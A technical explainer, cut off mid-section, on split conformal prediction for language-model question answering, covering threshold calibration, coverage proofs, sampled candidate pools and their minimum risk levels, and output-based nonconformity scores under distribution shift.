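# Conformal prediction for language-model answers using scores from internal representations

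## Split conformal prediction for a question-answering model

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that converts a model's output into a set of possible answers. The user chooses a risk level α, such as 10 per cent, and the method returns a set for each new case. On average, at most that share of the sets omit the correct answer. The method works with any model, however accurate, and requires only one fairly weak assumption about the data. When applied to a question-answering language model, it gives the user a list of candidate answers instead of a single answer of unknown reliability. Stronger models tend to produce shorter lists.

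Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the mathematical framework to *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and co-authors. They credit the split version, which is commonly used with large models, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The original "full" method refits the model for every possible answer to every new question, which is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters. The split version keeps the trained model fixed and uses a separate set of labelled examples for calibration.

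Split conformal prediction requires the user to supply a score that measures how badly a given answer fits a given question. Most work on language models computes this score from the model's output, using the probabilities of its words or how often it repeats an answer. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compute part of it from the model's intermediate calculations, hypothesizing that such a score is more reliable when the questions change. The statistical guarantee is the same for any score, so testing this hypothesis requires experiments.

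### From token probabilities to a threshold

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) puts modern vocabularies at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model computes a raw value z for each token and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. A low τ concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high τ spreads it more evenly, but the tokens' ranking by probability stays the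 same.

A language model turns text into final probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below it. A layer's output for one token is a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read its hidden states and so has white-box access. A customer who buys answers through a company's interface usually sees only the text, sometimes with a few token probabilities.

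Token probabilities are a poor measure of trust when taken at face value. Kotla and Kotla point out that a token with probability 0.7 may be wrong half the time or a tenth of the time, depending on the input. A user who can tolerate one failure in ten therefore can't choose a cutoff from the probabilities alone. Split conformal prediction sets the cutoff by measuring how low the model's scores for the correct answer tend to fall on questions whose answers are already known.

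The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with four options. The reliability score F(a; x) is higher when answer a to question x is more trustworthy. For now, F can be the probability that the model assigns to the option's letter. The nonconformity score is 1 − F, so it is higher for less trustworthy answers. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the temperature and the formula for F.
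2. Collect a calibration set of N questions with known answers, which played no part in step 1.
3. Compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer to each calibration question. The wrong options are ignored at this stage.
4. Sort the N scores from low to high and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k comes out larger than N, set q to infinity.
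5. For a new question, score every option and keep each one whose nonconformity score is at or below q. The options that remain form the prediction set.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives these steps for an image classifier, using one minus the probability of the true class as the score. Wang and colleagues use the same rule for language models and change only F.

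### An example with nineteen questions

Take N = 19 and α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that the correct answers to the 19 calibration questions have these nonconformity scores, already sorted:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, **0.81**, 0.96

The model gave the correct option a probability of 0.98 on the first question and 0.04 on the last. The threshold is q = 0.81, so for a new question we keep every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.19.

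| Option | Probability | Nonconformity score | At or below 0.81? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | kept |
| B | 0.24 | 0.76 | kept |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | dropped |
| D | 0.06 | 0.94 | dropped |

The prediction set is {A, B}. If the model had put 0.93 on A and spread the rest over the other options, the set would have been {A}. If its probabilities had been close to uniform, at 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, the set would have included all four options. The size of the set therefore indicates the model's uncertainty.

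The prediction set also depends on the risk level α. At α = 0.25, the threshold drops to the 15th smallest score, 0.59, and only A remains in the set for the table above. At α = 0.05, the threshold rises to the largest score, 0.96, and the set includes all four options. Below 0.05, the formula requires a 20th score that does not exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every option. In general, N calibration questions can support an informative set only if α is at least 1/(N+1). The user also has to choose α in advance, because trying several values on a question and keeping the set that looks best voids the guarantee.

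### Why the error rate holds

Let t be the nonconformity score of the correct answer to the new question. We don't know t when the question arrives, but the prediction set consists of the answers that score at or below q, so it contains the correct answer exactly when t ≤ q. The method's coverage is the probability that t ≤ q.

Now put all N+1 scores in order, the N calibration scores together with t. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, t has no tendency to land in one place rather than another. When no two scores are equal, t takes each of the N+1 possible ranks with probability 1/(N+1). If its rank is r, exactly r − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so t is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when r ≤ k. There are k such ranks, and therefore

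P(t ≤ q) = k/(N+1) = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉/(N+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so if no scores are tied, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(N+1). With 19 questions and α = 0.1, coverage is 18/20, exactly 90 per cent. With 1,000 questions, it lies between 90 and 90.1 per cent. The error rate is therefore almost exactly the α that the user chose, and the sets are not enlarged for extra safety.

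The formula uses N+1 because the new question is ranked along with the N calibration questions. Using N instead lowers coverage in small samples. With 20 calibration questions, a plain 90th percentile is the 18th smallest score, which by the argument above gives coverage of 18/21, or about 86 per cent. The correct k is 19, which gives coverage of 19/21, or about 90.5 per cent.

When scores are tied, the lower bound on coverage still holds, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, because a tie at the threshold can only let more correct answers in. The upper bound no longer holds, and coverage can be well above 1 − α. Ties are common with language models, since a score that counts how often an answer appears among ten samples can take only a few values. Ties also make it important to keep answers that score at or below the threshold, not just below it. If every answer received the same score,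 the correct rule would keep all of them, but a strict inequality would keep none and coverage would be zero. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) write the rule with a strict inequality in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*. They count only scores above the threshold as misses in their coverage argument, so this is probably a slip of notation, but a programmer who copied it literally could lose coverage.

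Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe the procedure as a statistical test applied to each candidate answer. The test's hypothesis is that the question with this answer attached looks like one more calibration example. Its p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the answer's own, plus one, divided by N+1. The prediction set contains the answers whose p-value exceeds α. In the example, two calibration scores are at least as high as option B's 0.76, so B has a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15 and is included. Option C has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, which does not exceed α = 0.10, so it is excluded. Option A's p-value of 0.35 is not an estimate of the chance that A is correct.

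### What "of the same kind" means

The proof assumed only that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed set of questions, even though these are dependent, since each draw changes what remains. A team satisfies the assumption if it labels a random 1,000 of its users' past questions for calibration and applies the threshold to the rest. It has no such assurance if it calibrates on history questions and deploys on physics questions, and a later section explains what goes wrong in that case.

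Random sampling does not break exchangeability. Wang and colleagues group each question and its correct answer with all the random draws used to generate and score the model's responses. If the same randomised procedure handles every question independently, these groups are exchangeable, and so are the scores. Raising the temperature or rewriting the prompt after calibration changes the procedure, so the old threshold's coverage guarantee no longer applies.

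Step 1 has a similar purpose. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable given the data used to build the score, which for a language model include its training text. If calibration questions from a public benchmark leaked into that text and the users' questions did not, the model will tend to rate the correct calibration answers too highly, the threshold will be too low, and the prediction sets will miss the correct answer at a rate above α. Tuning the score on the calibration set also violates this condition, though less severely. A researcher who tries five temperatures on the calibration questions and keeps the one with the smallest sets has used the same questions for both tuning and calibration. The usual solution is to tune on a separate batch of questions.

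### A worthless score keeps the guarantee

The proof does not require F to be a good score. If we replace F with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each answer without reading the question, coverage is still at least 1 − α, but the sets are large. A wrong option's score, like the correct option's, is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. With N = 19 and α = 0.1, each option therefore stays in the set with probability 0.9, so the average set contains 3.6 options for a four-option question and nine for a ten-option question. The user learns almost nothing about the answer from such sets, even though the error rate is certified to be at most 10 per cent.

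At the other extreme, a perfect score would give every correct answer a lower value than any wrong answer to any question. The prediction set would then contain only the correct answer for 90 per cent of questions and be empty for the rest, for an average size of 0.9. No method with 90 per cent coverage can have a smaller average, because a set that contains a correct answer has at least one member. At the same coverage, an informative score can therefore reduce the average size from 3.6 options to no less than 0.9. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the "single most important decision" in using the method.

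Kotla and Kotla obtained prediction sets that were valid but of little use. They applied conformal prediction to the next token produced by Gemma-2B, an open model with two billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Their score added up the probabilities of all tokens from the most likely down to the correct one. With 3,000 calibration examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and a target of 90 per cent, the sets covered the correct token 91.2 per cent of the time. They held 847 tokens on average, with a median of 612. The sets were this large because the calibrated threshold was 0.9847, and the last few percentage points of probability below it were spread over hundreds of very unlikely tokens. Kotla and Kotla then removed tokens that never received appreciable probability and lowered the temperature to 0.1, which reduced the average to 4.3 tokens at 89.7 per cent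 coverage. They chose that temperature on the calibration set, so the strict guarantee does not apply to the second result. However, reusing the calibration data cannot explain such a large reduction in set size, which came from changing the score without changing the model.

A good score ranks true candidate answers ahead of false ones. According to Zeng and colleagues, calibration provides coverage, and the size of the prediction sets depends on this ranking. Because only the order of the scores matters, a transformation that preserves it, such as replacing the probability with its logarithm, leaves every prediction set unchanged.

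The order has to hold across questions as well as within each one, because the same threshold applies to all of them. Suppose that in half the questions the correct answer scores 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.2, while in the other half the correct answer scores 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.9. The correct answer always ranks first, but a 90 per cent guarantee forces the threshold up to 0.8, which lets in every wrong answer from the first half. A score that ranks answers perfectly within each question can therefore produce unnecessarily large sets if its scale varies between questions. This is a concern for any score built from a model's internal states, since the raw size of such quantities differs between questions and between models.

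Noise in the score can also put a worse answer ahead of a better one. Zeng and colleagues give a toy example with two candidates. The better one's ratings have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the worse one's have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,000. The worse candidate gets the higher rating in nearly half of all draws. Conformal prediction uses only one draw per candidate, so it cannot distinguish a consistently high rating from a lucky one. Rewording a prompt is enough to cause such fluctuations in a language model, and a wrong answer whose score fluctuates widely will often fall below the threshold.

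Wang and colleagues state that they leave the conformal procedure and its theorem unchanged. They claim that a score computed partly from hidden states ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than a score computed from the output alone, and that the prediction sets should therefore be smaller.

### Coverage is an average

A coverage of 90 per cent is a long-run average over questions, and coverage for a particular question may be much higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which 90 per cent of people belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. A method that always covers the truth for group A and never for group B has 90 per cent coverage but is useless to people in group B. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property of at least 1 − α coverage for every possible input, and no method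 can achieve it in general without further assumptions.

In question answering, coverage can vary with the size of the set. A set with all four options always contains the correct answer. If 40 per cent of questions receive such a set and overall coverage is 90 per cent, then coverage on the remaining questions is (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 83 per cent. A user who assumes that a smaller set has a 90 per cent chance of containing the correct answer would be too optimistic. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend grouping test examples by set size and reporting the coverage of the worst group, and Wang and colleagues report a version of this check that uses miscoverage. Using one minus the probability as the score tends to give the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it covers hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. The cumulative score from the next-token experiment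 was an attempt to make coverage more even, but it gives somewhat larger sets.

When the groups are known in advance, such as medical and legal questions, setting a separate threshold for each group restores the guarantee within it. Each threshold is then computed from fewer calibration questions, which matters because the guarantee also averages over random draws of the calibration set.

The probability in the proof is also taken over the draw of the calibration set. A user calibrates only once, and the resulting threshold may be a little too high or too low, so long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l, where l is (N+1)α rounded down. This is because the coverage equals the share of all correct-answer scores at or below the k-th smallest of N draws, and that share has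 a Beta distribution regardless of how the scores are distributed.

For N = 1,000 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates describe coverage between 0.88 and 0.92 as typical, and suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. For the 19 questions in the example, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), which also has a mean of 0.9 but a standard deviation of 0.065. Although the theorem holds for small N, a user with 19 calibration questions has about a 42 per cent chance of getting a threshold whose true coverage is below 90 per cent, and about an 8 per cent chance of getting one whose coverage is below 80 per cent. The standard deviation falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many labelled questions.

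### Measuring miscoverage and set size

Two figures summarise how a conformal method performs on test questions. The empirical miscoverage rate (EMR) is the share of questions whose prediction set contains no correct answer. It measures validity, meaning whether the method keeps to its risk level. The average prediction set size (APSS) is the average number of answers per set, and it measures efficiency.

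EMR and APSS are informative only when read together. A method that returns every option has an EMR of zero and the worst possible APSS, and one that returns nothing has an APSS of zero and an EMR of one. Lowering α reduces EMR but raises APSS, which is called the validity–efficiency trade-off. In the example, the set grew from one option at α = 0.25 to two at 0.1 and four at 0.05. Each score has its own curve of APSS against EMR as α varies, and a better score has a smaller APSS at the same EMR. Wang and colleagues compare scores this way, at matched risk levels and on the same sampled answers.

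When calibration and test questions are exchangeable and ties are rare, the theorem puts the expected EMR between α − 1/(N+1) and α for every score, so two scores should differ only in APSS. An EMR far below α suggests many ties and unnecessarily large sets rather than a better score. Measured EMR also varies between runs because the calibration and test sets are finite. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives a standard deviation of about 0.013 for a single run with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test questions at α = 0.1, so a measured EMR of 0.12 is unremarkable.

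Larger deviations usually mean that something is wrong with the set-up, as in the next-token experiment. When Kotla and Kotla lowered the temperature to 0.1 without trimming the vocabulary, they measured coverage of only 76.4 per cent against the target of 90. With 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples, the standard deviation should be under one percentage point, so the result is some fifteen standard deviations too low. A threshold left over from another temperature would produce such a fall, and so would a strict inequality combined with probabilities that round to the same value. Kotla and Kotla attribute the drop to the low temperature, but a fixed temperature is part of the score, and the theorem covers any score. A correctly calibrated threshold would have maintained coverage by producing larger sets.

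Researchers commonly run this check by splitting one benchmark at random into calibration and test halves and averaging the results over many splits; Wang and colleagues use 100. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable whatever the benchmark contains, so a coverage close to 1 − α confirms that the code works but provides no evidence that real users' questions resemble the benchmark. That resemblance is the part of the exchangeability assumption most likely to fail in practice.

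Multiple choice has been a convenient setting because the options are given and always include the correct one. For an open question, the candidates have to be sampled from the model, and no threshold can recover a correct answer that the model never produced.

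## Sampled candidate answers and the lowest risk level they allow

The procedure can score every option in a multiple-choice question, but a free-form question has too many possible answers for that. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits answers to open questions to 36 tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁶² strings of that length. Most of these strings are nonsense, but the sensible ones include many wordings of the same answer, and a benchmark usually records only a few of those wordings as correct.

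### The candidate pool

Methods for open questions use a pool of candidates instead of a full list of answers. The model answers each question M times, with fresh random draws each time, and the distinct answers become the only candidates. For multiple choice, a program reads the option letter from each response. For open questions, it groups responses that mean the same thing, such as "Lake Champlain" and "It is Lake Champlain". On calibration questions, the program also compares each group with the reference answer and marks those that count as correct, which are called admissible answers.

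*SConU* (short for selective conformal uncertainty) samples 20 responses to each four-option question, 10 to each open question, and 50 to each question in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. It uses a temperature of 1.0 and top-p sampling at 0.9, which means that each token is drawn from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. *Beyond Surface Statistics* uses the same settings for Layerwise CP, its method with a score from hidden states.

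TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, includes the question "Who was the man behind The Chipmunks?" Ross Bagdasarian created the cartoon group under the stage name David Seville. Suppose the reference answer is "David Seville", and ten samples give Ross Bagdasarian four times, David Seville three times, Walt Disney twice and Alvin once. The pool then has four candidates, or three if the program recognises that Bagdasarian and Seville are the same man.

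### Errors in grouping and marking

A program that compares wording would put Bagdasarian and Seville in separate groups, splitting the votes for one correct answer between two candidates. It might also reject Bagdasarian because the name looks nothing like the reference answer.

The opposite error is to accept a wrong answer. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses a matching rule with several tests, and an answer needs to pass only one. An answer passes one of these tests if it shares with the reference more than a quarter of the distinct words that appear in either. "John Quincy Adams" would therefore match the reference "John Adams", because two of the three distinct words are shared. Azizi acknowledges that the rule can accept wrong answers and miss valid paraphrases.

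Azizi also measured how much the results depend on the encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The grouping step merges responses whose lists are similar enough, and one of the matching tests compares lists in the same way. Azizi kept the sampled responses and the cutoffs fixed and changed only the encoder. The share of TriviaQA pools containing a match for the reference was 78 per cent with the default encoder, 94 per cent with a second and 100 per cent with a third. The third encoder merged nearly everything, so its perfect coverage with exactly one group per set is not evidence of good performance.

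Set size also depends on whether responses with the same meaning are counted separately. *SConU*, by Wang and colleagues, reports an average of 9.18 responses per prediction set, out of ten sampled, for the open model Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA. Removing responses with duplicate meanings reduced the average to 1.03.

None of these errors breaks exchangeability, as long as the same program handles calibration and test questions. The theorem still holds, but it applies to answers that the program accepts, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the set contains an accepted answer for 90 per cent of questions, but for 5 per cent of all questions it contains an accepted answer and no correct one. Then at most 85 per cent of the sets contain an answer that is both accepted and correct. Measured miscoverage can't reveal this gap, because the same program marks the test questions. When the program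 rejects correct answers, it inflates the scores of calibration questions and makes the sets larger than necessary. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection that looser definitions of correctness may admit incomplete or misleading responses.

### The calibration score

A multiple-choice question has one correct option, but a pool may contain several admissible answers or none. The calibration score uses the best of them:

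s = 1 − max F(a; x), taken over the admissible answers a in the pool, and s = ∞ if there are none.

The maximum is the right choice because a prediction set counts as a success if it contains at least one admissible answer. That happens exactly when the most reliable admissible answer falls at or below a finite threshold.

Let F be the share of samples that give a particular answer. If the program treats Bagdasarian and Seville as the same man, F is 0.7 and the calibration score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it counts the names separately but accepts both, the score is 0.6, from Bagdasarian's four samples. If it accepts only Seville, the score is 0.7. If the model had always answered Bagdasarian, a program that accepts only Seville would assign an infinite score even though every answer was correct.

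An example's score is infinite when no finite threshold could have produced a successful set for it. If enough calibration examples have infinite scores, the threshold is infinite too.

### The sampling floor

Suppose that f of the N calibration pools contain no admissible answer. Adding the new question's pool gives N+1 pools, of which at least f are failures. Under exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the N+1, so its own pool fails with probability at least f/(N+1). The prediction set is drawn from the pool and must miss at least as often, whatever the threshold. The lowest risk level that the sampled pools can meet is therefore

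α_l = f/(N+1).

In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues derive the same formula by averaging a loss over the N+1 questions, where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

When N = 99, f = 12 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Only 87 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite and the procedure returns the whole pool. About 12 per cent of pools contain no admissible answer, so the sets miss about 12 per cent of the time, more than the 10 per cent the user asked for. The floor is 12/100 = 0.12.

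At α = 0.12 the threshold is the 88th smallest score, which is still infinite. It becomes finite only at α = 0.13. In general, the threshold is finite when α is at least (f+1)/(N+1), one calibration question above the floor. This gap hardly matters with thousands of questions. The uncertainty in f matters more, because 12 failures in 99 pools are compatible with a true failure rate between roughly 6 and 20 per cent.

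Infinite scores also require a correction to the coverage proof. The proof equated success with the new score t being at or below the threshold q, but when both are infinite, t ≤ q holds even though the set contains no admissible answer. The validity proof for Layerwise CP uses the same equivalence without excluding this case, although Wang and colleagues state elsewhere that the guarantee is meaningful only above the floor. The argument still shows that the probability of getting both a finite threshold and a set with no admissible answer is at most α. A team can therefore keep its guarantee by declining to certify any set at that risk level when the threshold is infinite.

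The program can avoid the floor on multiple-choice questions because it can list the options. A score computed from option probabilities covers all four options whether or not the model sampled them, so the SConU procedure imposes no floor on scores that don't use the sampled pool. A frequency score could also keep unsampled options as candidates by giving them a frequency of zero. At risk levels below the floor, the sets would then contain every option, which is valid but uninformative. For open questions, the corresponding set would contain every possible string.

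### Measured floors

The lowest risk level that the sampled answers allow in *SConU* varies widely between models and subjects. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, and MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams.

| Benchmark | Model | Samples per question | Floor α_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Qwen-2.5-14B | 10 | 0.334 |
| MMLU-Pro, highest floor of any subject | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50 | 0.272 |
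| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 0.164 |
| MMLU-Pro, psychology | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 0.015 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Vicuna-7B | 20 | 0.286 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Vicuna-13B | 20 | 0.256 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 0.004 |

On MedMCQA, about a third of the pools lacked the correct letter after ten draws, even though each question has only four options. Random guessing would miss it in about 6 per cent of pools, so these failures come from confident mistakes. Top-p sampling makes them worse because, if the model gives a wrong letter a probability of 0.9 or more, the sampler never draws another letter, however large M is.

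The figure of 0.272 for LLaMA-3.1-8B is the highest of the floors that Wang and colleagues calculated for 14 subjects, each with 381 to 500 questions. They used the maximum so that one risk level would suit every choice of calibration subject, and set α to 0.28. A floor averaged over subjects would be too low for the hardest ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, the highest subject floor is 0.164, about twice the mean of 0.083.

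They also chose α after computing the floor from calibration data, whereas the theorem requires a risk level fixed in advance. With hundreds of calibration questions, the effect should be small. The floors matter more in practice. With these sampling settings, someone using the 14-billion-parameter model for medical questions could not get a guarantee better than about one miss in three from the sampled pools. Any error rate reported for Layerwise CP on these benchmarks also cannot fall below the floor of its own pools.

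### Dropping the failed pools

Earlier methods, such as ConU, avoided infinite scores by removing failed pools from the calibration set. ConU is a 2024 method for open questions and a predecessor of SConU. According to Azizi, ConU's coverage guarantee requires a correct candidate for every calibration question and assumes one for every test question. The guarantee therefore covers only questions whose pool contains an admissible answer, and a user cannot tell which questions those are.

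In the example with 99 questions, removing the 12 failures leaves 87 finite scores. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 80th smallest score, because ⌈88 × 0.9⌉ = 80. Coverage among questions with a successful pool is 80/88, or about 91 per cent. If 12 per cent of new pools fail, coverage over all questions is about 80 per cent.

A team that keeps the failures and chooses α = 0.2 also uses the 80th smallest score, so both teams return the same set for every question. The team that drops the failures reports 90 per cent coverage and the other reports 80 per cent, only because the percentages refer to different populations of questions.

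*SConU* and Layerwise CP both keep calibration questions for which no sampled answer is correct. In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues argue that removing these questions unrealistically assumes that sampling always finds a correct answer, and that it narrows the range of uncertainty in the calibration set. Keeping them gives coverage of at least 1 − α over all questions if the threshold is finite. *SConU* also rejects some test questions that look unlike the calibration set, which is a correction for distribution shift.

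### Drawing more samples

A larger pool of sampled answers lowers the minimum achievable risk only through questions the model sometimes answers correctly, and it helps less when correct answers are rare. If each draw is correct with probability 0.2, ten draws are all wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and fifty draws almost never are. If the probability is 0.01, ten draws are all wrong 90 per cent of the time, and fifty draws are still all wrong 61 per cent of the time.

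*SConU* can use calibration to choose the number of draws. For each calibration question, it counts how many draws the model needs before a correct answer appears. It sorts these counts and takes the one at position ⌈(N+1)(1−β)⌉, where β is the acceptable share of pools with no correct answer. A new pool of that size contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − β, by the ranking argument from the coverage proof. This guarantee applies to the whole pool, so trimming the pool to a smaller set introduces further errors. If more than a share β of the calibration questions never get a correct answer, the required number of draws is infinite, so β also has a floor.

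In the experiments, the share of failed pools stayed below β. For LLaMA-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, it was 8.8, 17.7 and 27.3 per cent at β = 10, 20 and 30 per cent. For Qwen2.5-14B on MedMCQA, it was 8.15 per cent at all three values of β, which suggests that a single draw was enough each time. That is hard to reconcile with the measured floor of 33 per cent with ten draws, because a model that succeeds on 92 per cent of questions with one draw can't fail on more of them with ten. Both results can be right only if they come from different questions or different rules, for example if the experiment that gave 8.15 per cent excluded questions that the model never answered correctly.

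*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., 2024) lets the number of samples vary. According to Azizi's summary, it calibrates a rejection rule, which discards some sampled responses, and a stopping rule, which ends the sampling. An easy question might then need two samples and a hard one thirty, which saves computation on easy questions. However, sampling must have a limit, and at any limit, questions beyond the model's knowledge still produce no admissible answer. The share of questions without an admissible answer at that limit becomes the lowest risk level the method allows.

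Larger models help only modestly in Azizi's experiments. With 50 responses per question, 61.1 per cent of pools contained a match for Qwen3-8B and 66.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. Their match labels agreed on 81 per cent of questions, compared with the 50 to 53 per cent expected if failures were independent. Adding samples from a second model would therefore recover fewer answers than if the models failed independently.

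### Promising coverage only where the pool can succeed

Azizi calls a question matchable if its pool of sampled answers contains a match for the reference answer, and studies guarantees that apply only to such questions. The model writes five clarified versions of a question and then gives ten answers to each. The program groups the 50 responses and ranks the groups by size. The score of the matching group is the share of responses in the groups ranked above it, so a match in the largest group scores zero. A question with no matching group receives the maximum score of 1. The method divides each score by a weight that increases with disagreement among the responses.

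The tests covered six benchmarks with 2,104 questions in total. The main comparison used three open models with roughly four to nine billion parameters and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark reached the target. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled the share of matchable questions to three decimal places, so the sets included every match in the pools. The lowest coverage was 20.7 per cent, for Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, where the sets held only 1.66 groups on average. In multiple choice, a small set suggested a confident model, but it can equally come from a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

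If calibration uses only matchable questions, those whose pools contain a match, coverage is at least 1 − α among matchable test questions. Dropping the failures gives the same kind of conditional guarantee. To make this guarantee usable, Azizi trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether its pool will contain a match, and calibrates on the questions predicted to have one. Let ρ be the share of these selected questions whose pools contain no match. Coverage among selected questions then lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. If ρ is larger than α, no threshold can reach the target of 1 − α even in this group.

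Across 78 evaluations on five models, mean coverage was 74 per cent for the passed questions and 65 per cent for all questions. By the bounds above, these averages imply that ρ was between about 16 and 26 per cent, well above the α of 10 per cent. The classifier was weak. Given one matchable and one unmatchable question, it ranked them correctly about 67 per cent of the time. In the other 42 evaluations, the classifier was even weaker or had only one kind of question to learn from, so Azizi replaced it with a reference based on the true labels. Including these evaluations raises the mean coverage of passed questions to 83 per cent, but a deployed system would not have the labels.

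A detector that runs after sampling can use more information, and it ranked such pairs correctly 78 per cent of the time. It adds a "no match" label to the set when it predicts that the pool has failed. If the label counts as a success when the pool has in fact failed, coverage rises to 92.4 per cent. To reach this figure, the detector added the label for 46 per cent of questions, and the label was wrong for 43 per cent of those.

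## Why scores from the model's output fail when calibration and deployment differ

The threshold for a prediction set comes entirely from the calibration questions. If the users' questions or the model's settings change afterwards, correct answers may score higher or lower, and the old threshold then covers a different share of them.

### Four scores from the output

An output-level score uses only the final token probabilities or the sampled text. The first worked example used one minus the probability p(a) of option a. Statisticians call this score LAC, after "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers":

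LAC(a) = 1 − p(a).

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) convert the model's raw values for the tokens A, B, C and D into four probabilities that add up to 1.

The cumulative score that Kotla and Kotla applied to next tokens comes from a method called adaptive prediction sets (APS):

APS(a) = Σ p(b), over all options b with p(b) ≥ p(a).

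A randomised version counts only a random fraction of a's own probability.

The frequency score needs no probabilities. If n of the M sampled responses give answer a, its score is 1 − n/M. This is the conformal form of self-consistency, which *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes as using agreement among independently sampled answers as a proxy for confidence.

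The table shows these scores for the four-option question from the first worked example, with ten samples added.

| Option | Probability | Samples | LAC | APS | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.24 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues also take a weighted average of the option's probability and its frequency. With equal weights, option B has a reliability of (0.24 + 0.3)/2 = 0.27 and a nonconformity score of 0.73.

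Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. If p_c is the share of samples in meaning group c, then

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally. The ten answers in the Chipmunks pool split four, three, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.28, or 0.80 if the program treats Bagdasarian and Seville as the same person. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be zero.

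A prediction set needs a score for each answer, but entropy describes the whole question, so all candidates in a pool share the same value. A threshold on entropy would keep the whole pool or nothing. The coverage theorem would still hold, but no set could include Seville without also including Disney. Wang and colleagues therefore use an entropy over the output only to judge whether a question looks unusual, and build the set from answer-level scores. Entropy can also weight an answer-level score, like the disagreement weight in Azizi's method.

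### What an old threshold covers

Let F_cal(v) be the share of calibration-type questions whose correct answer scores at or below v, and let F_dep(v) be the same share for deployment questions. For open questions, this is the score of the best admissible answer, which is infinite if the pool has none. With a large calibration set, the threshold q satisfies F_cal(q) ≈ 1 − α. Coverage at deployment is F_dep(q), so

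loss of coverage = F_cal(q) − F_dep(q) ≤ max |F_cal(v) − F_dep(v)|, taken over all v.

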